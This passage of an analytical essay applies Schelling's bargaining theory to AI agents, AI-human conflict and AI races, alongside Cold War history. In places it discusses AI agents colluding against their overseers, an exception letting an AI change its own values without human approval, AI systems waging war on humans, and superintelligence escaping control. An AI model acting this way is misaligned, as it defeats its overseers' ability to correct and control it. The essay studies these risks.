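This program's weakness is that it defects if the other program contains a single extra space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more tolerant program, which cooperates if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. They can prove that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By a theorem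 of logic, this is enough to give them such a proof. A program that defects can never exploit them.

Programs can also simulate each other. One design cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average, and all the others copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this method also works against programs that are hard to interpret, as long as the simulating program can run them.

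However, Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure against hostile opponents. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal, one pair of matching programs can enforce an even split and another can enforce 70 for Bob and 30 for Alice. If Alice submits the first and Bob the second, the programs don't match and both get nothing. The agents still need something like a focal point to choose matching programs.

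### Demands for 50 and 70 per cent

DiGiovanni's model drops the assumption that the agents will find matching programs. It divides bargaining at a time *T*, when both agents first know the single program each has committed to. After *T*, the programs specify each agent's demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource according to them. If not, each agent follows its specified policy, which may be to fight.

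Before *T*, an agent can do three kinds of things. It can prepare, by thinking or by developing better ways to commit. It can commit to all or part of a program, for instance by promising never to accept less than half while leaving the rest open, or by handing the decision to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.

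Closing a channel is useful to an agent, Alice, that plans to adopt a careful program but can't yet commit to it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, expecting Alice to see it and adapt. If he knows she can't see it, he has less reason to try. Alice is like a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold so that the other driver can't influence her by throwing away his steering wheel. But Bob can close his channel too, and then neither will learn of the other's dangerous commitment in time to respond.

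Suppose Alice commits to accepting no less than 50 per cent of the resource and Bob to accepting no less than 70. A fight would destroy much of the resource and leave each with only 20 on average. Both commitments could still be sensible gambles. Bob could have had 50 without a dispute. If he demands 70, he gets it if Alice is flexible but gets 20 if she has committed to 50, so the demand is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that she has committed is below 40 per cent. If Alice stays flexible, she expects only 30, because Bob would find out and demand 70. If she insists on 50, she gets it if Bob has not committed to 70 but gets 20 if he has, so insisting is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he has committed is below two thirds. If Bob's estimate is 30 per cent and Alice's is 50, both commit and each ends up with 20 on average.

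The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why Alice and Bob might not want the option of withdrawing their demands when they discover a clash. If Bob knew that Alice would withdraw whenever their demands were incompatible, he could safely demand more.

### Changing what happens after the clash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of two agents that keep their demands but agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

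In a formal version that Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, each agent gets at least what it would have got by giving in to the other. In the example, Alice would have got 30 by accepting Bob's demand, and Bob would have got 50 by accepting hers. These add up to only 80, so both guarantees can be met.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
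|---|---|---|
| Alice gives way | 30 | 70 |
| Bob gives way | 50 | 50 |
| The demands clash and they fight | 20 | 20 |
| The demands clash and they use the fallback | 30 | 50 |

Alice still demands 50 and Bob 70, but with the fallback they lose 20 units between them instead of 60. Neither ends up with more than they would have had by giving in.

The fallback can still encourage stubbornness beforehand. Suppose Bob had thought it 50 per cent likely that Alice was committed. Without the fallback, demanding 70 would have been worth only 45 to him on average, so he would have asked for 50. With it, he gets at least 50 by demanding 70, so he may as well try. Alice then gets 30 instead of 50, and would have done better to offer no fallback.

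Alice therefore needs to make her offer depend on how Bob sets his demand. She could require that he demand no more than he would from an agent that offered no fallback. But if Bob expects every agent to offer a fallback, he can demand 70 from all of them and still meet that requirement. A stricter test is whether he would have made the same demand if he had known beforehand that Alice would offer no fallback. Only the stricter test fully protects Alice in this example, but DiGiovanni leaves open which test agents would need.

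Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to remove the temptation by keeping the structure of the original game. In one of their examples, two stubborn players lose 9 each and two that yield get 3 each. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the stubborn one gets 5. The players agree to choose between symbolic versions of the same moves, and bind themselves to carry out a different result for each combination. They now lose 2 each if both are stubborn and get 4 each if both yield. If only one yields, it gets 3 and the stubborn one still gets 5. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the relative stakes unchanged, so the players should choose as they would have originally, and no result is worse for either player. The scheme requires binding joint commitments, including a promise by one player to pay the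 other.

An agent could also protect itself by giving its successor a surrogate goal. The successor would care about something harmless, such as keeping a worthless token intact, slightly more than about its real goal. A blackmailer would then get more leverage by threatening the token. The successor would make the same concessions as it would without the surrogate goal, but if bargaining failed, the blackmailer would destroy only the token.

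Agents may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Agents or their developers may also accidentally rule out every improvement. DiGiovanni warns that a rule against an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve. He suggests an exception for when the AI cannot reach anybody. That exception seems riskier than he allows, because a badly designed AI could misuse it. Adopting the surrogate goal while people are still in charge would avoid this problem.

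### War between AI and humans

Humans may also be one of the parties to the bargaining. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain. He thinks AI systems could fight a civil or guerrilla war even without a government of their own.

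Goldstein starts from a standard model in which war wastes resources, so both sides should prefer a deal. Suppose they dispute something worth 1 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. But if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, war seems to be worth 0.56 to each, and no split can satisfy both.

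Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them, because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. People who regard AI as a mere tool may also assume that humans are certain to win.

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning, those odds may change. Suppose humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance in ten years. Fighting now is worth 0.64 to them. In ten years, fighting would be worth 0.64 to the AI side, which would then have no reason to leave humans more than 0.36. If the AI side cannot commit to leaving them more, humans have a motive for preventive war. Some compromises would themselves shift power, such as an AI accepting an off switch, which makes it weaker, or humans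 allowing it to improve itself, which makes it stronger.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would have no obvious limits. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. With his payoffs, each side does best to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In Schelling's examples, that confidence came from conspicuous limits that applied to both sides, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and biological weapons may not affect them. Humans then could not retaliate in kind for an attack on a city, so a rule against attacking cities would protect only humans.

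AI systems depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, and an agreement to spare these in return for sparing cities would be fairly easy to recognise. Goldstein mentions a similar idea, a published list that matches each human city to a cluster of chips. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. But a secure base would make them more powerful, which could cause the power shift he fears. Giving them one also fits poorly with his suggestion that humans make it harder for AI systems to act together. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities has neither drawback and would give humans less reason to strike early.

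### What an agent would have to verify

Tennenholtz's programs receive each other's exact text, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. In practice, an agent may only be able to question another from outside, or may know only that both come from the same company. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma partial information about each other, more information made more cooperation possible. Such transparency would help AI agents avoid fighting, but Duclaux and colleagues regard the added cooperation as a danger, because agents that are supposed to check each other's work could cooperate against their overseers.

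DiGiovanni's model doesn't require agents to read each other's code, but it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. The formal results on safe Pareto improvements also require Alice to verify what Bob would have demanded in a situation that never arose. She might be able to do this by reading Bob's code if he is a short program, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a modern AI model this way.

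Secure hardware can help with part of the problem. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes protected areas of a chip that can prove to outsiders which code is running inside them. They could also let an agent prove that it has deleted information, which would help Alice convince Bob that she is not keeping a record of his demands. But researchers have broken into some of these areas by measuring, for example, how long operations take. Even a perfectly secure area could prove which model is running but not how it will behave in a dispute.

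An agent might therefore do better to hand the decision to a small program with simple rules, as Schelling's company gave its buyer a price limit and no power to exceed it. Another agent could check the program, but it would also have to check that nothing else, such as the first agent's owner or another copy of the first agent, could override the program or undo what it had done. In a dispute with humans, the AI side would find commitments even harder to check, because a government has no code to inspect.

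## The case that Schelling is an unreliable guide

The proposals for deterrence, reassurance, a coordinated slowdown and bargaining between AI agents differ sharply, but all borrow from Schelling and assume his theory is broadly sound. Some scholars think the theory was a poor guide even during the Cold War. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that Schelling gave conflicting advice and based it on a simplified view of history.

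### Wanting stability while using risk

In his work on arms control, Schelling sought strategic stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines this as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to turn to nuclear weapons during a conflict. But at almost the same time, Schelling recommended the "threat that leaves something to chance", which works by making disaster more likely. Gavin thinks the two goals conflict.

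Schelling wanted governments to be able to make threats by raising the risk of war in a crisis, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose. He also wanted governments to have weapons that they need not fire in haste. These goals are logically compatible, since a driver who speeds up to frighten a hitchhiker still wants good brakes. But if the brakes were so good that no speed was dangerous, speeding up would not be a threat. Anything that makes crises safer also weakens threats of this kind, so a government that relies on them has a reason to keep crises somewhat dangerous.

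### The Berlin memorandum

Schelling applied his theory to a real crisis in 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in Berlin, and the Western powers could not hold the city with conventional forces. On 5 July Schelling wrote a memorandum, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", which President Kennedy read later that month.

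Schelling thought an early threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a local battle, since the fighting would then either pause or grow into general war. He wanted the United States to plan instead for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying the target would be incidental. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, describes a sequence in which the United States would send a small force along the motorway to Berlin and, if it met resistance, use nuclear weapons while sending messages and showing restraint. Gavin takes this to include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

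Nitze thought the plan would fail because the Soviet Union could do the same. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, he said that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and the United States would then use twelve. Sooner or later somebody would decide to strike first with everything. Gavin adds that Soviet leaders might have mistaken the first demonstration for the start of a general attack.

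American intelligence agencies considered the same question that October. The table summarises the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961), which assumed that small-scale fighting over Berlin had already begun.

| American action | How Soviet leaders might read it | Their likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear test as a demonstration | Possibly a bluff | A similar demonstration at most |
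| A strike on an isolated military target outside the Soviet Union | A serious warning, or mere intimidation | Some military reply, perhaps not nuclear |
| One strike on an isolated site inside the Soviet Union | Possibly an all-out attack; if not, proof that America would run much greater risks | A nuclear strike on a similar site, and a push for talks |
| Strikes on troops or airfields in East Germany | A refusal to accept local defeat | A nuclear counterblow and a move for talks, or possibly general war |
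| Strikes on about 100 Soviet targets | General nuclear war | An all-out counterattack |

The estimate partly supports both men. As Schelling hoped, a strike on Soviet soil would probably have convinced Soviet leaders of American resolve and made them want to negotiate. But they would also have hit back, as Nitze feared, and the CIA could not say whether the talks would produce terms the West could accept. The mildest signal was safe but would not have convinced Soviet leaders. These were American guesses, and the head of Air Force intelligence complained that they left out more useful military options and the diplomacy that would have accompanied them.

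Nitze's own alternative was hardly safer. In October 1961 he told Kennedy that limited nuclear use would tempt the Soviet Union to launch a full strike, and that the United States should seriously consider launching one first. Kennedy approved a plan that kept selective nuclear strikes as one option. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline a few days earlier, so the disagreement was never tested.

### Whether weapons or politics cause wars

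Schelling and his colleagues worried that surprise attacks, accidents, escalation or arms races could start wars that neither side wanted. Gavin thinks they drew these fears from a misreading of the past. For example, they saw Pearl Harbor as an attack without warning, although both governments understood that war was likely because the United States had been demanding that Japan give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia. The main surprise was where Japan struck. Most historians now think that political decisions caused the First World War, rather than mobilisation timetables forcing it on unwilling governments. Britain and France had the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other.

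If political aims cause wars, limits on weapons will not prevent them. The Berlin crisis fits this view. In Gavin's account, it ended in 1963 with a political bargain in which the United States kept West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. The right response to Khrushchev also depended on what he wanted. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet affairs at the State Department, recalled in *Living in the Question?* (Gould 2003) that most senior officials believed Khrushchev was trying to expand Soviet power, but others thought he might be trying to stop East Germany from collapsing. A show of resolve might discourage expansion but could make a frightened government more dangerous.

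Gavin's examples show that governments seldom stumble into war. None of those earlier cases involved nuclear missiles, which can leave leaders only minutes to decide, so they are weaker evidence about crises that do. A government may also choose a small war for political reasons and end up in a much larger one that it did not intend.

### Whether stability is worth its price

Strategists never agreed on how hard it was to achieve stability. If a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, extra weapons on the other side do little harm. Yet in the 1960s American strategists worried about Galosh, a Soviet missile defence system, though few American experts expected it to work. Gavin suggests the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste money on it.

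The arms control treaties of 1972 limited the number of weapons, but both sides then spent heavily on making them more accurate and harder to destroy. The Soviet SS-20 missile was mobile, which the United States had described as stabilising, but it was aimed at Western Europe and its deployment started a new political crisis. Relations had been better after 1963, when the United States still had far more nuclear firepower. Gavin claims only that stability failed to improve relations, not that it made them worse.

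Stability could also conflict with protecting allies. West Germany depended on an American promise to use nuclear weapons if Soviet armies invaded. If the United States had fully accepted that such a war would destroy it too, West Germans might have stopped believing the promise and built their own bomb. Gavin thinks the Soviet Union might have gone to war to stop them.

### Bombing as a message

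The bombing of North Vietnam is the closest thing to a real test of signalling by measured force. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Johnson and his defence secretary adopted Schelling's idea in 1964 while looking for ways to increase military pressure on the North. Schelling's friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, helped turn it into a plan. The bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 and moved slowly towards the main cities. The reasoning, according to Clodfelter (2015), was that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would see the threat to his country's few industries and stop supporting the insurgents in the South.

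He did not stop. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025) points out that the insurgents fought infrequently and needed few supplies, so bombing did little to hold them back. The bombing may also have strengthened the North's will to fight. The Vietnamese diplomat Tran Quang Co, whom the economist Melissa Dell quotes, said his people had never been as united as when America was bombing them.

The two governments also had trouble communicating. In May 1965 the United States stopped the bombing for five days. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper, 2017) recounts how Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. Townsend Hoopes, a former defence official, remarked that Rusk had not explained why the Americans didn't let the phone ring longer.

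Rolling Thunder was an imperfect test of Schelling's advice. He had suggested stopping the bombing after three weeks, but it went on until 1968. In *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter attributes the campaign's failure partly to Johnson's political restrictions on the bombing, and finds that the American air campaigns of 1972 had a different political effect. But by 1972 the United States was trying to leave Vietnam and asking for much less, so the later campaigns cannot show that harsher bombing would have worked in 1965. The basic mistake was to assume that Ho Chi Minh valued his factories more than he valued uniting the country. Under Schelling's theory, a threatened punishment must be worse for the target than giving in, but the theory provides no way to measure how bad giving in would be.

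### Coercion with other parties watching

Schelling's main examples involve two sides, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons, as Greitens (2026) notes in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*. Critics also argue that coercion works less well when countries have many connections to one another. A country under sanctions can trade with others, and other countries may reduce their dependence on the one imposing the sanctions. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to bring one neighbour under control, but the invasion led Finland and Sweden to join NATO.

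Schelling did consider that onlookers might doubt a government that had backed down elsewhere. But onlookers who see a threat carried out may also decide they need protection from the country that made it. So concern for reputation can be a reason for restraint as well as firmness.

### The defence of the theory

A theory of bargaining does not determine which bargains are worth seeking. The game of Chicken shows why throwing away a steering wheel can work, but not that anyone should play. The conflict Gavin finds in Schelling's advice also comes partly from the situation, because nuclear rivals want both to use the danger against each other and to keep it under control. An accurate description has to include both motives. However, these points defend the theory better than they defend Schelling, who also advised governments on what to do.

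The theory can also explain why signals fail. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) reprints a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling discusses how a country might bargain during a nuclear war by sparing enemy cities. He wrote that this would work best if the enemy understood what was happening, still controlled its own forces and could eventually communicate. Strikes on the enemy's weapons would make all of this harder, because they would be noisy, could disrupt its command and might rush its decisions.

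If this defence counts every success as support for the theory and blames every failure on bad signalling, no evidence can count against the theory. The theory is useful only where analysts can use it to identify bad signals in advance. In Vietnam they could have done so to some extent, because Schelling had said that a compellent threat needs a deadline, a clear demand and a believable assurance. The United States could not easily have checked whether Hanoi had stopped helping the insurgents, and a gradual campaign set no obvious deadline. But Johnson most needed to know how long Hanoi would hold out, and he could not have learned that from the theory.

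### The objections that apply to AI

West Berlin's geography and the failings of the 1972 treaties matter mainly to the history of the Cold War. Gavin's point about accidental war also applies poorly to AI. Even if governments rarely fight wars that nobody chose, an AI system that its developers cannot control could cause a disaster that nobody chose.

The problem with the Berlin memorandum also applies to MAIM. A small cyberattack on a training run could look like a technical fault or a bluff, while a missile strike on a data centre would probably bring a strike in return. MAIM has one advantage over the memorandum, since sabotage can begin far below the level of nuclear war and leave more time to stop.

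Supporters of MAIM want remote data centres, clear rules and inspections. These measures would make war less likely, and so would weaken MAIM wherever it deters mainly through the danger of war. This criticism has less force against a coordinated slowdown, which does not need a threat of war to work.

Other countries are the more serious problem for a slowdown. Gavin advises asking both how a new technology affects the balance between the leading powers and how it spreads to everyone else. If the United States and China slowed down together, other countries and companies would have time to catch up, so the two countries might have to restrain them as well. Allies that rely on America's lead in AI might also decide to build powerful systems of their own.

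In a 2026 interview on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, Gavin urged policymakers to put politics and state interests first when they assess technologies such as AI. This is good advice for anyone negotiating limits on chips or training, since such limits are unlikely to survive a war over Taiwan. But political interests may change. If governments came to believe AI could escape their control, they would share a new interest, and Schelling's theory is largely about how rivals can act on a shared interest while they remain rivals.

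## Does an AI race recreate the fear of surprise attack?

Rivals can cause a disaster that they all want to avoid. Schelling began his chapter on surprise attack with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. The householder may shoot for the same reasons.

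### When fear alone makes a strike worthwhile

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to wait or strike. The table gives the payoffs for one of them, and the other is in the same position.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 4 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, and a state that is sure its rival will wait does best by waiting too. If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, a state's average payoff is 10(1 − *p*) if it waits and 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* if it strikes, so striking is better when *p* is above one third. A state in this position would strike only because it fears being struck.

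The more a state gains by striking first, the less fear it takes to make it strike. If striking a waiting rival brings 9.5, the threshold for *p* falls from one third to one ninth. If it brings 12, striking is better whatever the rival does, so a state will strike even without fear. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both states strike and get 4 instead of the 10 they would get by waiting. Reassurance can prevent war by lowering *p* below the threshold, but not in this last case.

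Schelling asked whether fears of surprise attack would reinforce each other. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent for each. If the payoff from a successful first strike is 8, 20 per cent is below the threshold at which fear justifies striking, so neither state strikes out of fear, and each can see that the other has no reason to. If the payoff is 9.5, 20 per cent is above the threshold and both strike at once. Between calculating players, then, fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain.

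The danger can grow gradually if fear makes people more likely to shoot, as it might a nervous householder. Schelling saw a similar pattern in warning systems. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and a rule that reduces one error increases the other. A government that is more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival more to fear. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 4 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 8 per cent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 40 per cent, which is high enough to make a deliberate strike worthwhile in the first example. Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check the other's orders for responding to an alarm.

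### Forces that survive a first strike

In an Old West gunfight, either man could kill the other, but both would not necessarily die, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling wanted nuclear forces to give both sides this assurance.

Suppose each state's weapons in the example could survive an attack. Striking first might then bring only 5, because the rival would retaliate, and being struck might bring 3, because the victim would still have the means to bargain. A state now does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of its rival striking is more than five in six. If a war brings 4 to each side no matter who starts it, waiting is better unless the rival is certain to strike. Secure weapons also give a government time to find out whether an alarm is false.

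By this reasoning, Schelling thought the United States had to keep looking for ways to detect Soviet submarines but should hope not to find any, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to strike first if it was confident its submarines could survive an attack. He also showed that larger arsenals can be safer. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker would need just over 200 missiles to reduce an arsenal of 200 below that level, but more than 2,400 to do the same to an arsenal of 800.

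Both superpowers eventually put many missiles in submarines, and neither launched a surprise attack. That fits the theory, but Gavin's doubts about accidental war apply here too, since the superpowers may never have been close to attacking.

### Three ways of going first with AI

People who compare the AI race to a surprise attack may mean any of three acts, and going first achieves something different in each.

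| Act | What going first achieves | What the rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to build powerful AI | A lead, which may not last | Catch up, steal the model or attack the project |
| Attacking a rival's AI project | A delay, or the end of the project | Attack the other side's project or retaliate with other weapons |
| Using AI to strike a rival's forces | Possibly disarming the rival | Retaliate with whatever survives |

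An AI race resembles Schelling's burglar problem only in that a state may race because it expects its rival to, even though it would prefer that neither did. Unlike a surprise attack, racing destroys nothing and takes long enough for the rival to respond.

MAIM relies on the threat of attacks on AI projects. Such an attack is more violent but still differs from Schelling's case, in which the first striker gains by destroying the weapons that would otherwise hit it. Bombing a data centre normally leaves the rival's missiles and hackers untouched, so two states that fear sabotage have little reason to rush to commit it first. That would change if the data centres ran the AI that carried out or blocked cyberattacks, because destroying them would then disarm the rival. A third party could also provoke a war. Schelling cited Arthur Lee Burns, who had considered how a mischievous country might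 start a war between two others with an act that either could blame on the other. A cyberattack on an AI company could suit this purpose because its source may be hard to establish.

Using AI to strike comes closest to the original problem. If AI could find submarines, disable command systems or shoot down missiles that survived a first strike, it would raise the payoff from striking first and lower the payoff from being struck. The threshold in the example could fall from five sixths back to one third or less, and states that wanted peace would again have reason to fear each other.

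### Fear of a rival's growing strength

A state attacks pre-emptively when it thinks its rival is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from growing stronger. The householder who shoots the burglar is acting pre-emptively, while a government that bombs a data centre years before the AI inside could threaten it is acting preventively.

A state can calm a pre-emptive fear by showing that it isn't preparing to attack. This doesn't remove a preventive fear, because a rival that is sincerely peaceful today may behave differently once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why this can cause war even between rational governments. A rising state is often willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later showed that the danger is greatest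 when power shifts a lot in a short time.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period gives the winner everything in both periods and costs each side 20. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so war is worth 140 to it (160 − 20). By the second period, its chance will have fallen to 10 per cent. The rising state could then get 70 by fighting (90 − 20), so it would leave its rival no more than 30. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first period, peace is worth at most 130 to the declining state, which therefore fights. If the declining state's chance fell only to 30 per cent, peace could be worth as much as 150 to it, and the two could make a deal.

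A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of such a shift. Patell and Guest's power shift problem is the same difficulty seen from the leader's side.

### When leaders might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI would produce such wars. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quoted the four variables they used:

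- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different forms of preventive action would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Suppose a preventive attack would do a state 10 units of harm and domination by its rival would do it 100. If the attack is certain to prevent domination, it is worthwhile once the chance of domination exceeds 10 per cent. If it works only half the time, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. A leader who thinks war will come sooner or later will also see less of the harm from war as a reason not to attack now.

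Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. A revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which need not lead to full-scale war. Defenders of MAIM mainly expect a trailing state to attack the leader instead. A state that already has AGI might be more willing to attack because it knows how valuable AGI is and may be able to attack without heavy losses, while a trailing state has to guess at that value and fight a stronger opponent. These are judgements about an unprecedented situation, so they are better evidence about which dangers to watch than about how likely war is.

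Burdette and Demelash thought an attack would be most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit to whoever got it first. Clark noticed that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. In a crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than in office, but the result suggests that this belief could increase the pressure to attack and cut short the discussion of whether to do so.

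### Whether the reasons for racing are reasons to hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used this belief to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Without endorsing either assumption, Katzke and Futerman argued that anyone who accepts both should expect China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and perhaps to attack it. They called such an attack pre-emptive, but it would usually be preventive, since it would come before the United States had the system.

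They considered three ways in which the United States might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might keep its project secret, but the data centres and their energy use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race itself. The two countries would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety, although advocates of racing want a lead partly to gain that time. The United States also gains little by racing if China can steal the results, and if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

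The premises also imply that victory would be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army could do great harm to its own makers if they lost control of it. To gain such an advantage, it would probably have to improve very suddenly, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have overwhelming power within their own country, and could end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

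Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

However, a race starts much more easily in another of their examples. Suppose American leaders think that their own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build one if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build their own. In this example, a race starts if they think the rival is more than 10 per cent likely to build one, while in the earlier illustration the threshold is almost 90 per cent.

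The two examples differ because the second counts only the danger of losing control. If building superintelligence also carried a 50 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the combined danger would be 55 per cent, and the United States would build it only if it thought China more than 55 per cent likely to build it. The case against racing is therefore strong if an American project is likely to provoke an attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, the case has to rest more on the other two dangers.

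### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its model begins when a race to AGI is already under way and either of two states could deploy a system. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* each state's loss in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the average payoffs are:

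- for the first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other state: −(1 − π)*D*

An AI catastrophe would hurt both states whichever one caused it, so the same expected loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. But deploying AGI has a positive average payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which has the same form as the paper's threshold for a nuclear first strike. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because each state deploys there even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

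Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, and a system has an even chance of being safe. The suicide region then runs from 20 to 120. If AGI is worth 60, the first state to deploy it loses 30 on average, but the other loses 50, so both want to be first. If *D* rises to 200, the region runs from 20 to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states race at a loss, without discouraging anyone from going first. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe systems or by sharing the prize.

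This result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. The model does not compare going first with neither state deploying, which would be the equivalent of mutual waiting in the surprise-attack game. If waiting has some chance of preventing the disaster, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *r* if the state waits, and both get 0 if neither deploys. When AGI is worth 60 and *D* is 100, the expected payoff is −50*r* from waiting and −30 from going first, so going first is better only if *r* is above 60 per cent. If *D* is 200, *r* has to be above 80 per cent.

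This largely explains why other models have more hopeful results. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the choice before a race has started, and finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also slow down together. The bleaker model applies to a state that is convinced its rival will not stop.

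The cancellation also requires that both states' systems be equally safe. If a state thinks its own AGI is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, a *D* of 100 adds 10 to its gain from going first, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment in the example. Such a state has more reason to race the more it fears catastrophe. A state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to wait, though few governments are likely to think so. A state that would receive half the prize anyway has no reason to bear the cost of deploying first. The model assumes that longer safety research makes AGI safer, but the comparison is between two states that could deploy at the same moment, so it leaves out what both would gain by waiting.

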